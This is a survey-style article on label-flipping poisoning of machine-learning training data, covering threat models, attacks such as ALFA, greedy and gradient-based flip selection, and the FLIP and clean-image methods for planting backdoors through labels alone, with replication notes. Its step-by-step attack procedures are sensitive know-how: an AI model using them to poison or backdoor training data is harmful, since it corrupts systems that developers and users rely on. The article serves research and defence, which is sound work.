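# Label-flipping attacks on training data and the defences against them

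## What a label flip is and who can make one

In a label-flipping attack, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model by changing some of the labels in its training data. A label is the answer the dataset gives for an example, so a flip might mark a spam email as "not spam" or a truck as a car. The attacker leaves the emails, photographs or app files themselves unchanged. A model trained on these data fits the false labels along with the true ones. Label flipping is a form of poisoning, the term researchers use for any tampering with training data meant to change the trained model. It is probably the simplest form, since the attacker only needs a way to change labels and no skill at forging images or text.

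### How labels shape a model

In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on many examples, each with a label, an answer attached to it. The label can be a class (spam or not spam), a number (the price of a house), a rating, or a choice between two responses. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the task classification when the labels are classes and regression when they are continuous numbers. The model uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn each input into a prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss small.

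That procedure does not check whether a label is true. An example with a false label changes the parameters as any other example does, and often changes them more, because a model that has mostly fitted the right pattern makes a prediction far from the false label.

After training, the developer evaluates the model on a test set, which contains examples kept out of training. A trained classifier in effect divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class. Label flips do damage by moving the decision boundary, the line or surface where the prediction changes.

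A small example shows how flipped labels move a classifier's boundary. Ten negative training examples lie at x = 0 and ten positive ones at x = 10. The classifier averages the positions in each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. The averages are 0 and 10, so the boundary is at 5. An attacker then relabels four of the positives as negatives. The negative class now has ten examples at 0 and four at 10, so its average is 40/14 ≈ 2.86. The six remaining positives still average 10, so the boundary moves to (2.86 + 10)/2 = 6.43. The classifier now labels a point at 6 as negative instead of positive, although neither that point nor any training example has moved.

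Which labels the attacker flips matters as much as how many. If the attacker had flipped two positives and two negatives, the averages would have become 2 and 8, and the boundary would have stayed at 5. Random flips tend to cancel like this, but an attacker can choose flips that all move the boundary in the same direction. With four flips, the boundary moves past 6 only if all four labels are positives, and a random draw of four from the twenty labels produces that about 4% of the time (210 of 4,845 possible draws).

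Chosen flips also do more damage than random ones in realistic models. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, report that random flips can do far less damage than the most harmful set. Finding that set exactly is computationally intractable, so attackers use approximations. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, found that chosen flips reduced the model's accuracy substantially more than the same number of random flips. Their attack did serious damage with only 5% of the labels altered.

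The type of model matters too, though less predictably. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers flips in two standard datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Two linear models, whose decision boundaries are flat, clearly lost accuracy. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 percentage points. But in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a test on a different problem, a random forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels were false. A claim that a type of model resists label flips therefore means little without the dataset and the flip rate.

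### Flips, other tampering and honest mistakes

Cinà and colleagues restrict the term label-flip poisoning to attacks that alter only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker slightly edits the inputs and leaves the labels correct, for instance because human experts assign or check them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for attacks that alter both inputs and labels or fabricate whole examples. NIST defines label flipping more broadly, to include an adversary who generates new training examples with wrong labels.

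The strict definition is more useful for judging defences. An injected example can be anything the attacker can write, so it may look odd. A flipped example is a genuine input with the wrong label, so a defender who inspects only the inputs will find nothing wrong with it.

An attacker can also poison training data without flipping labels, as in an attack on the email filter SpamBayes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker can send spam stuffed with words that legitimate emails use. These messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, and the filter then gives legitimate mail a higher spam score.

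Honest mistakes are harder to tell from flips because both leave a real input with a wrong label in the dataset. They are also common. ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, remains a standard benchmark for image recognition. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, asked trained annotators to relabel the ImageNet-1k validation set from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier. Others took expertise to spot, such as a biologist's photograph of a sidewinder that was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a nearly identical snake.

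This figure depends on who checks the labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counts 11.1% of labels as wrong using the same annotations, after excluding images the annotators were unsure about, and 15.7% using an earlier relabelling of the same 50,000 images. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. For the test set of CIFAR-10, which has just ten classes, Guo puts the error rate at 0.8%, counting a label as wrong when the most common vote among about 50 people is for another class. All these rates come from validation and test sets, so they are only a rough guide to error rates in the much larger training sets, which fewer people have rechecked.

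Suppose a training set has 12% honest errors and an attacker flips another 1%. A perfect detector of wrong labels would return about twelve honest mistakes for every flip. This does no harm if someone corrects all of them, but it makes the problem harder for a defender who wants to know whether an attack took place, or who deletes whatever looks wrong. Intent also affects where the errors fall. Honest annotators confuse classes that look alike, whereas an attacker puts errors where they move the model's decision boundary most, or hides them among the honest ones.

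### Who changes the labels, and what they know and want

A threat model describes the attacker that a defence has to withstand. For label flips, it specifies who controls the labels, what the attacker knows, how many labels the attacker can change, and the attacker's goal.

Users control the labels wherever a company trains on their feedback. The clearest real case of label flipping by users is in Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, a first-hand account of Google's defences, Bursztein (2018) says that advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how much extra spam got through, if any.

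Other well-known incidents fit the definition less well because the attackers supplied new inputs. Cinà and colleagues recount how extremists poisoned Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels, falsely tagged as Jewish baby strollers. NIST lists a case at VirusTotal, which collects suspicious files and antivirus verdicts on them, in which someone submitted many similar variants of one ransomware family to get it misclassified.

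Paid workers also supply labels, especially for language models, where contractors rate responses. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes an anonymous contractor for various AI companies who said they sometimes picked the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. Marking the worse of two responses as the better one is a label flip in the strict sense. But this is one unverified account, and the contractor doubted the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating prompts. Neither this case nor the Gmail case includes a measurement of harm, so nearly everything known about the damage label flips can do comes from experiments.

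Companies also buy labels from outside vendors, and anyone who can edit a vendor's files can edit the labels. Zhao and colleagues name third-party data vendors as an entry point for poisoning.

Sometimes no person assigns the label. Cox also reports that contractors lost their jobs for having AI do their work, so some labels sold as human judgment came from a model. Malware detection relies on software labels openly, since developers often train detectors on the verdicts of antivirus engines. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) exploited this by adding tiny malicious-looking patterns to harmless Android apps, so that the engines classed them as malware. Several detectors trained on the resulting data became unusable when as few as 1% of the samples were poisoned. Strictly, this attack combines label flipping with changing the data itself, since the attacker edits the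 app to get the false label.

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data, the model and its settings, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about them. Grey-box attackers fall in between. An attacker without access to the real model can train a substitute on similar data, choose flips that hurt the substitute, and hope they also hurt the real one. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker because that is the worst case. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence is in use and chooses flips to get round it, so tests against only attackers who ignore the defence are weak evidence that it works.

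The flip budget is the largest number or share of labels that the attacker can change. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split it into two parts: the share of the data whose labels the attacker can reach, and the share of those labels that the attacker may flip. An attacker who can reach 10% of the data and flips half of those labels alters 5% of all labels, as does one who can reach half of the data and flips a tenth. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that wider reach can do more damage than flipping a larger share within a narrower reach, presumably because it offers more examples to choose from. Their attacker is strong, though, because it reads the model's parameters in every round of training and picks new flips each time, which a bribed crowd worker could not do. Defenders can also restrict the budget, and Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples any one user can contribute.

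An attacker may want the model to make more errors on all kinds of input. NIST notes that this may take a large share of false labels, and that the developer will usually see the damage in ordinary performance figures. The attacker may instead want errors only on chosen inputs, such as one sender's emails or one class of vehicle. A third aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Most backdoor attacks edit training inputs to insert the trigger, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels.

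An attacker can make a model misclassify chosen inputs by flipping only a few labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at Melbourne junctions, of which 84% were cars and under 3% trucks. Relabelling 48 truck clips as cars made the network classify 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 clips were picked at random from the trucks, so the attack required choosing a class but not particular clips within it. Their share of the truck clips used for training, about 26%, explains the result better than their 0.5% share of the whole dataset.

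Dahme's numbers need some care. If the untouched network had recognised nearly all trucks, no longer recognising them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Accuracy did not fall, so either the network was already getting many trucks wrong in some other way or variation between training runs hid the loss. The results also list a run with 192 flipped trucks, more than the roughly 182 in the training set. These details do not affect the underlying argument that failing to recognise a class cannot lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the test examples.

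### Measuring attacks and filters

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the trained model classifies correctly. It is the natural measure of general damage but, as the truck example shows, a poor measure of attacks on a rare class. In the class-average example, the model would still classify all test points at 0 and 10 correctly after the attack, so clean accuracy would be 100%.

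For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and nearly normal clean accuracy. Some researchers also use the term for attacks that have no trigger. Dahme's 95.7%, for example, is the share of ordinary truck recordings that the network classified as cars.

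A filter is a defence that deletes, down-weights or relabels suspect training examples. Its precision is the share of flagged examples that are flips, and its recall is the share of all flips that it flags. If a training set of 1,000 examples contains 50 flips, and a filter flags 100 examples of which 40 are flips, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%.

Many filters give every example a suspicion score, and the defender chooses the threshold for flagging one. Changing the threshold trades precision against recall, so researchers also report metrics that cover all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn flipped example scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Its maximum is also 1, but random guessing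 gives only about the share of flips in the data, here 0.05.

When flips are rare, AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions of the same filter. The filter above flags only 60 of the 950 clean examples, about 6%, which is compatible with a high AUROC. But a defender who deletes all 100 flagged examples loses 60 clean ones to remove 40 flipped ones. AUPRC is more sensitive to these false positives.

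## How an attacker chooses which labels to flip

The harm from one flip depends on how it changes the trained model and on which other labels the attacker has flipped. To find the most harmful set of flips, an attacker would have to predict the outcome of training for every set within the flip budget.

### The attack as a bilevel problem

Researchers write this as a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose outer objective depends on the solution of an inner one. The inner problem is the victim's training and the outer one is the choice of flips. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, set it out for a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each of the m training examples has a switch uᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker flips that label and 0 otherwise. The attacker also has a validation set of n correctly labelled examples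 on which to measure the damage. With a flip budget of p, the problem is:

- Outer: choose u₁, …, uₘ, at most p of them equal to 1, to maximise (1/n) Σⱼ loss(w; xⱼ, yⱼ), the average loss on the validation set.
- Inner: w is the set of parameters that minimises the average loss on the training set after the flips.

The attacker controls w only through the labels, so evaluating one candidate set of flips means training one model. Even tiny datasets have too many candidate sets to test every one. There are about 5×10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100, and an attacker who could train a thousand models a second would need some 17 billion years to try them all. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 labels and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

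Practical attacks avoid the search by making a guided random draw, solving an easier substitute problem, or working one flip or one training step at a time.

### Attacks on support vector machines

Most of the early attacks were on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier for two classes. In its basic form an SVM gives each input a score f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the class from the sign of the score. Training minimises

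½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The first term favours a wide gap between the classes. The second is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary whose score has a magnitude of at least 1, and grows linearly as the score moves from there towards the wrong side. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms.

An example with label +1 and a score of 3 has no loss, and removing it would not move the boundary. If an attacker flips its label, its loss under the same classifier becomes 1 + 3 = 4, which affects retraining. Examples the model classifies easily are therefore promising targets.

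An SVM can also draw a curved boundary by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With the common RBF (radial basis function) kernel, similarity decreases with distance, so each example mainly affects the boundary near it.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker with control over some training data can subvert an SVM. Their attack is a guided random search, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support vector machines under adversarial label contamination*, describe and refine. It runs as follows:

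1. Train an SVM on the true labels.
2. Make easily classified examples more likely to be flipped, and make examples near or beyond the boundary less likely.
3. Draw a random boundary. Favour flips of positive examples on its positive side and of negative examples on its negative side.
4. Flip the labels that come out on top, retrain, and measure the error.
5. Repeat from step 3 many times and keep the most harmful set.

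Random flips are weak because their effects cancel out. Step 3 avoids this by making the false labels all fit one alternative boundary, so together they rotate the boundary the model learns.

ALFA, the "adversarial label flips attack" of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, replaces the bilevel problem with an easier one. It looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits very badly and the retrained classifier fits well. If the fit changes that much, the classifier's boundary must have moved a long way. In this version the attacker and the victim no longer have opposing goals, because both want the retrained classifier to have a low loss on the flipped data. The attacker also needs no test set.

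The procedure alternates between two standard problems that ordinary software solves quickly:

1. Train an SVM on the true labels. For every example, record its loss under the true label and under the opposite one.
2. Put each example into the dataset twice, once with each label, and give the two copies weights that add up to 1.
3. Hold the classifier fixed and choose the weights. Weight goes to the false copies whose loss has fallen most relative to the original classifier, until the budget runs out. This is a linear programme.
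4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the SVM on the weighted copies. This is a quadratic programme, like ordinary SVM training.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the result settles, then flip the labels whose false copies have the most weight.

In the first pass there is no retrained classifier, so ALFA sets that classifier's losses to zero, and step 3 picks the examples furthest on the correct side of the boundary. Later passes drop flips that the retrained SVM would not fit and add ones that it would. ALFA usually converged within 5 to 10 passes, which took about three seconds for 300 examples. The resulting set of flips is not guaranteed to be the best one, because the weights can be fractions and the attacker has to round them.

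Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA on ten public datasets with three simple rules: flip labels at random, flip the labels of examples nearest the boundary, or flip the labels of those furthest from it. They recorded how many labels each method had to flip before the SVM's error reached 50%, which is no better than guessing on their balanced test sets. The table gives the averages over the ten datasets, each with 200 training examples.

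| SVM type | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| RBF kernel | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

ALFA needed fewer flips than any other method on all ten datasets when attacking SVMs with an RBF kernel. Against linear SVMs, it was no better on average than the furthest-first rule, which takes one line of code. This is probably because a distant example can shift a linear SVM's boundary more, whereas the RBF kernel limits every example to the same maximum influence.

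Nearest-first flips, which start with the points closest to the decision boundary, resemble honest labelling mistakes and were by far the least harmful. A model that tolerates such mistakes may therefore still fail under attack.

Some of the RBF results reflect weak models more than strong attacks. On one dataset, randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels was enough to reduce the SVM to guessing, which suggests that it had learned little to begin with. The two-dimensional examples give clearer evidence of what the attacks can do. Attacks that flipped 20 of 100 labels raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

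Biggio and colleagues proposed a correction to the SVM's kernel calculations to make it robust to label noise. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to attack the corrected SVM and found that the SVM resisted random flips but was still greatly harmed by the flips ALFA chose.

The 2015 paper added three variants:

- Alfa-cr lets each label take any value between two limits, moves all the labels gradually in the direction that raises the loss, and turns the most changed ones into flips.
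- Alfa-tilt uses the guided random search above but keeps the set that tilts the boundary most. (The printed formula maximises the cosine of the tilt angle, which would favour the smallest tilt, so it presumably has a sign wrong.)
- Correlated clusters grows several sets of flips in parallel by trying random additions, and discards the worst sets as it goes.

On five public datasets, with 20% of labels flipped, ALFA and these variants raised the error to close to 50%. With random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips, it barely reached 30%. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall but took much more computing time, and ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as well on two datasets. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also found that the RBF kernel can make an SVM easier to attack, although earlier theory had recommended kernels of this kind for robustness. That theory concerned attackers who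 can move training inputs arbitrarily far, and limiting the effect of extreme inputs does not help when the attacker changes only the labels.

### Choosing one flip at a time

The greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues is simpler and works on any model that is quick to train. The attacker flips one label, retrains the model, records the validation loss, and restores the label. After trying every label, the attacker permanently flips the one that produced the highest loss, then repeats the process with the rest. Choosing 20 of 100 labels this way takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 retrainings.

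The method accounts for how each flip changes the model, but it never reverses a flip. It can also miss groups of flips that do damage only in combination. The amount of computation grows quickly, and to choose 2,000 flips among 10,000 labels, the attacker would have to train about 18 million models.

Paudice and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier with hinge loss, using data on breast cancer, images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and emails for spam detection. Each experiment used 100 training and 100 validation examples, and the results are averages over ten random splits. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the classification error to 2.8 times its original value on the cancer data, 6.0 times on the digits and 4.5 times on the emails.

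These ratios depend on the starting error, and a sixfold increase is easier to reach when that error is very low, as it is for two digits that look quite different. The experiment also included no comparison with random flips, so it does not show how much of the damage came from choosing which labels to flip. Paudice and colleagues expect such an attack to pick examples far from the decision boundary, so they pair it with a defence that relabels examples to match their nearest neighbours.

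### Choosing flips during training

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi avoid the inner problem by looking only one training step ahead. They study collaborative training, in which many users send data or updates to a server and one user is malicious. In each round the server computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. The attacker looks for the flips that turn this gradient furthest from the direction it would have without them.

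The rule for choosing which labels to flip is derived for logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels 0 and 1 that outputs a probability σ(α·x), with parameters α. With N examples, example i contributes −(yᵢ − σ(α·xᵢ)) xᵢ / N to the gradient. The attacker minimises the inner product g·g′, where g is the gradient on the honest labels and g′ is the gradient after the flips. A small training step using g′ improves the model on honest data if g·g′ is positive and makes it worse if g·g′ is negative.

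Let sᵢ = −g·xᵢ. Example i then adds (yᵢ − σ(α·xᵢ)) sᵢ / N to g·g′, which is linear in the label yᵢ. Changing a label from 0 to 1 changes g·g′ by sᵢ/N, and changing it from 1 to 0 changes it by −sᵢ/N. The effects of different flips add up, so the attacker can score each possible flip by how much it lowers g·g′ and make the highest-scoring flips until the budget runs out. No other set of flips of the same size lowers g·g′ more in that round.

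Suppose the attacker controls three examples. The first has s = 3 and label 1, so flipping it lowers g·g′ by 3/N. The second has s = −2 and label 0, so flipping it lowers g·g′ by 2/N. The third has s = −5 and label 1, so flipping it would raise g·g′ by 5/N and help the victim. With one flip available, the attacker should choose the first example. An early version of the paper ranks examples by the smallest s alone, so it would select the third, which already has the label the attacker wants.

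With more than two classes, the attacker scores each wrong label an example could have, keeps the most harmful label, and ranks the examples by that label's score. The attacker can also steer the model towards chosen parameters by scoring each flip on how far it moves the training step towards those parameters. In two-class tests, this targeted attack did about as much damage as the untargeted one.

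On two-class image problems, an attacker with access to less than 25% of the data could keep the accuracy of logistic regression close to chance. On ten-class versions of the same datasets, flipping 5% of the labels cut test accuracy by 10 to 19%. The attack can have less of an advantage over random flips when the developer does not scale the inputs to a common range, because inputs with large values then dominate the ranking regardless of their direction.

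The 5% is not comparable with the budgets in the SVM experiments, because in this training procedure the true labels are restored after every round and the attacker gets a new random subset to work on. Over 200 rounds, the attacker gets access to nearly every example at least once. ALFA and the greedy attack choose their flips once, before training begins. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also present their result as the first evidence that label flips alone can make a model useless, but ALFA had already reduced SVMs to guessing in 2012.

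The scoring rule helps explain why they found wide access more valuable than a large share of flips within a narrow subset. The first section's two attackers can reach 10% and 50% of the data, and both flip 5% of all labels. If each makes the most harmful flips within reach and the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, the first attacker's flips average 0.8 standard deviations above zero and the second's about 1.75, so the second does more than twice as much harm per flip.

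The derivation assumes that the server averages the gradients it receives. Some servers use a more robust rule, such as the median of the submitted values for each parameter, or a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest 10% before averaging. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that the same choice of flips also worked against both rules, although it is no longer provably the best. The tests covered budgets from 5% to 45%, and a 10% trim could not remove every malicious contribution at the upper end of that range.

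Looking for unusually large updates did not help either. With scaled inputs, the attacker's gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% larger than honest users', because they came from genuine inputs with possible labels.

### Why deep networks tolerate random flips

A deep network usually has enough parameters to fit every label in its training set. Researchers have known since about 2017 that an ordinary image network can fit even entirely random labels. Such a network memorises wrong labels because training keeps reducing the loss wherever it is high, and the network's decision boundary is flexible enough to bend around a single mislabelled example. Yet networks trained on data with many random label errors often still classify new inputs well.

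Flipping labels at random is often a weak attack, partly because the wrong labels rarely outnumber the correct ones among similar examples. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 40% of its labels are changed to a random wrong class. Among examples that look like cats, 60% still have the label "cat" and only about 4.4% have any particular wrong label. The correct labels also push the parameters in a consistent direction, so the network tends to learn the shared pattern first and memorise the scattered exceptions later. Memorising these exceptions mostly affects predictions on very similar inputs.

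An attacker can remove this protection with the same number of flips. If the attacker gives all the false labels the same class, the margin shrinks to 60% against 40%. If the attacker also confines them to half of the cats, such as the dark ones, 80% of the labels in that half are false and the network will learn to assign dark cats to the false class. When a class is rare, the attacker may not need to flip a majority of its labels. In Dahme's experiment with vehicle sounds, relabelling about a quarter of the trucks made a network classify nearly all trucks as cars.

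The RBF SVM also has a flexible boundary, and more training data made it more resistant to label flips, especially random ones. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert enlarged the training set from 100 to 300 examples, the share of labels that had to be flipped at random to reach 50% error rose from 17.5% to 31.9%, averaged over the ten datasets. Each false label then had more correctly labelled neighbours. For ALFA, the share rose from 8.0% to 12.6%.

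Direct evidence on deep networks came later. In 2018, Paudice and colleagues cited work on random label noise in deep networks, but they attacked a linear model. *BadLabel* (2023) describes earlier label-flipping attacks as limited to simple linear models and two classes, and extends them to deep networks with many classes. It uses the chosen flips to test training methods designed to handle label noise, which is a harder test than the kinds of error researchers had been using.

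El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that their rule is also highly effective against a small two-layer network. The last layer of most classifiers is a linear classifier whose inputs are the earlier layers' outputs, so the attacker can compute the same scores from those outputs. This ignores how the earlier layers will change when trained on the flipped labels, and a two-layer network is far simpler than a modern image model. The evidence that chosen flips do more damage than random ones is therefore much stronger for SVMs and logistic regression than for large networks.

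### What the attacker has to know

The most effective attacks require the attacker to know a great deal. ALFA needs the training data and the type of SVM with its settings. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the system and leave attackers with less knowledge to future work. The greedy attack needs all of this and a validation set. Paudice and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic in practice but useful for finding the worst case. For the per-round rule, the attacker needs the honest gradient in every round in addition to all of this.

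None of these papers measures how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect flips chosen on a substitute model to work less well but do not test this. Some evidence suggests that attackers with less knowledge can still succeed, at least against linear models. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2017 label-flipping attack that was effective against SVMs and logistic regression without access to the model.

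The furthest-first rule needs only a rough idea of where the decision boundary lies, which an attacker could get from a model trained on similar data. It matched ALFA against linear SVMs, but against RBF SVMs it needed to flip 17.2% of the labels, compared with 11.0% for ALFA.

All the experiments also treat every flip as equally easy, although ALFA's formula allows some labels to be harder to flip than others. The most damaging flips are often the easiest to notice, because a reviewer is more likely to spot an obvious spam message marked as legitimate than a borderline one. An attacker who has to avoid notice would give up some of the flips these methods rank highest.

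## Planting a backdoor with labels alone

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the input and the label of some training examples. The best-known version, BadNets, adds a trigger, such as a small pattern of bright pixels, to the corner of some images and relabels them as the attacker's chosen class, called the target class. The trigger predicts the target class so reliably in training that the model learns to depend on it and later assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class.

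*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels. In its attack, FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), the attacker picks a trigger in advance and changes 2–3% of the labels. The trained model then responds to the trigger, even though it appeared in none of the training images. Researchers had generally thought that a developer with clean images was safe from backdoors, because a crowd worker who only supplies labels cannot add a trigger to an image.

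One obvious way to plant a backdoor with labels alone is to relabel images that already resemble the trigger. Jha and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, using a faint wave pattern as the trigger. They wanted the model to classify trucks with the trigger as deer. Relabelling the 1,500 trucks that best matched the pattern gave an attack success rate of 32%, compared with 23% for 1,500 random trucks. Both methods reached 95% with 5,000 flips, but that meant labelling every truck in the training set "deer", so the model stopped recognising trucks even without the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by more than nine percentage points, and trucks make up 10% of the test set.

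### How FLIP chooses the labels

Choosing the best labels for a backdoor is another bilevel problem. In FLIP, the attacker instead trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, then looks for labels that make training on clean images move a model's parameters along the same path. Researchers first used this technique, called trajectory matching, to compress a large training set into a small one with a similar effect.

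The attacker first trains networks called experts. For this, the attacker copies every truck image in the dataset, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them "deer", and trains each expert on the original dataset plus the copies. This gives each expert an ordinary backdoor. The attacker saves each expert's parameters at regular intervals during training and keeps the experts private. The main experiments used 50 experts, each trained for 20 passes through the data.

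**Step 2: optimise soft labels.** The attacker gives each clean image ten adjustable numbers, called logits, one per class. A standard function, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. These form a soft label, such as 60% truck and 40% deer. The attacker then repeatedly picks a saved set of expert parameters, θₖ, and takes two separate training steps from it:

- One step uses a batch of the expert's own training examples, including images with the trigger, and gives θₖ₊₁.
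- The other uses the same batch with the trigger removed and the soft labels in place of the original ones, and gives φₖ₊₁.

The attacker adjusts the logits to reduce the matching loss,

‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².

The loss is 0 if both steps end in the same place, and 1 if the second step does not move. If it were 0 throughout training, the clean images and soft labels would reproduce the expert, backdoor included. In practice the match is imperfect and the paths diverge. The calculation is feasible because it covers only one training step ahead, as in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack.

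The network's last layer helps explain how labels can replace a trigger in the training data. As in logistic regression, each image's label affects how far and in which direction its features move the parameters. A weighted mix of many clean images can move the parameters in nearly the same direction as images with the trigger would, even if none of them looks like the trigger.

**Step 3: turn soft labels into flips.** A crowd worker has to return one class per image, so the attacker gives each image a score:

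score = (largest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the true class).

The attacker flips the images with the highest scores, up to the flip budget, and gives each one the wrong class with the largest logit. Suppose an image of a truck has a logit of 2 for "truck" and 3.5 for "deer", the largest logit among the wrong classes. Its score is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, and its new label would be "deer". An image of a frog with 1 for "frog" and 1.8 for "cat" scores 0.8. If that is high enough to fall within the budget, the attacker relabels it "cat", although the attack concerns neither class.

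The score ranks the whole dataset at once, so it doesn't restrict the flips to trucks or the new labels to "deer". *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reports that of 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 gave the label "deer", so between 1,006 and 1,209 relabelled a truck as a deer. A defence that assumes all the flips share one true class or one false label will miss some of them.

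### Results and replication

Jha and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, a small image network. The table gives the attack success rate on trucks, averaged over ten training runs.

| Labels flipped | Wave pattern | Patches in four corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
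| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With 1,500 flips and the wave pattern, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. Flipping 1,500 random trucks lowers accuracy by about as much, so FLIP's selection strengthens the backdoor without reducing the loss of clean accuracy. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so if most of the new errors are on trucks, the model misclassifies about a quarter of all trucks even without the trigger. A developer who checks accuracy class by class might notice this.

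The attack was weaker on other models and on a harder dataset. With 1,500 flips and the wave pattern, it succeeded 82.4% of the time on the larger ResNet-18 and 69.5% on VGG-19, an older design. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, it succeeded 57.0% of the time.

Dey and Islam replicated the main result. With 1,500 flips, the wave pattern succeeded on 99.73% of trucks, averaged over three training runs, and clean accuracy was 89.47%, compared with 92.57% with clean labels. They used the flipped labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so this experiment tests the effect of the labels, not the procedure for finding them. They also ran the full procedure on three other pairs of classes, with success rates between 94.4% and 99.4%. One of these pairs was dogs and cats, where even a model trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

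In a second replication, Dey and Islam reached only 32.4% with a patch trigger in a single run, against the published 99.9%, although clean accuracy matched almost exactly. They explain that they put the patch in one corner, whereas the published result used all four. Jha and colleagues chose four corners so that the trigger would survive random cropping during training. The low figure is therefore not evidence against the original result, but both it and the weak three-pixel results suggest that the attack depends heavily on the trigger's layout.

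### Backdoors built from features already in the images

An attacker who is free to choose the trigger has an easier task, because some training images may already contain it. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, used this against multi-label classifiers, which list every kind of object in an image. Their trigger is a combination of objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light. The attacker finds the training images that contain all three and falsifies their labels in one of three ways:

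- Remove a label, so that the model overlooks an object such as the traffic light.
- Add a label, so that the model reports an object that is not there, such as a truck.
- Replace a label, so that the model mistakes a car for a truck.

The combination of objects has to appear in enough training images for the model to learn it. Chen and colleagues used one found in 1.5% of the images in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and one found in 5% of the images in two smaller datasets. Shorter combinations worked better because images with only some of the objects keep their true labels, which weakens the backdoor, and a longer combination has more of these partial matches.

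When the aim was to make an object disappear, the attack succeeded on 85.0% to 96.1% of the images with the trigger, depending on the dataset and model. These rates cover only images that a clean model had classified correctly. Average performance over all object classes fell by at most 1.5 points.

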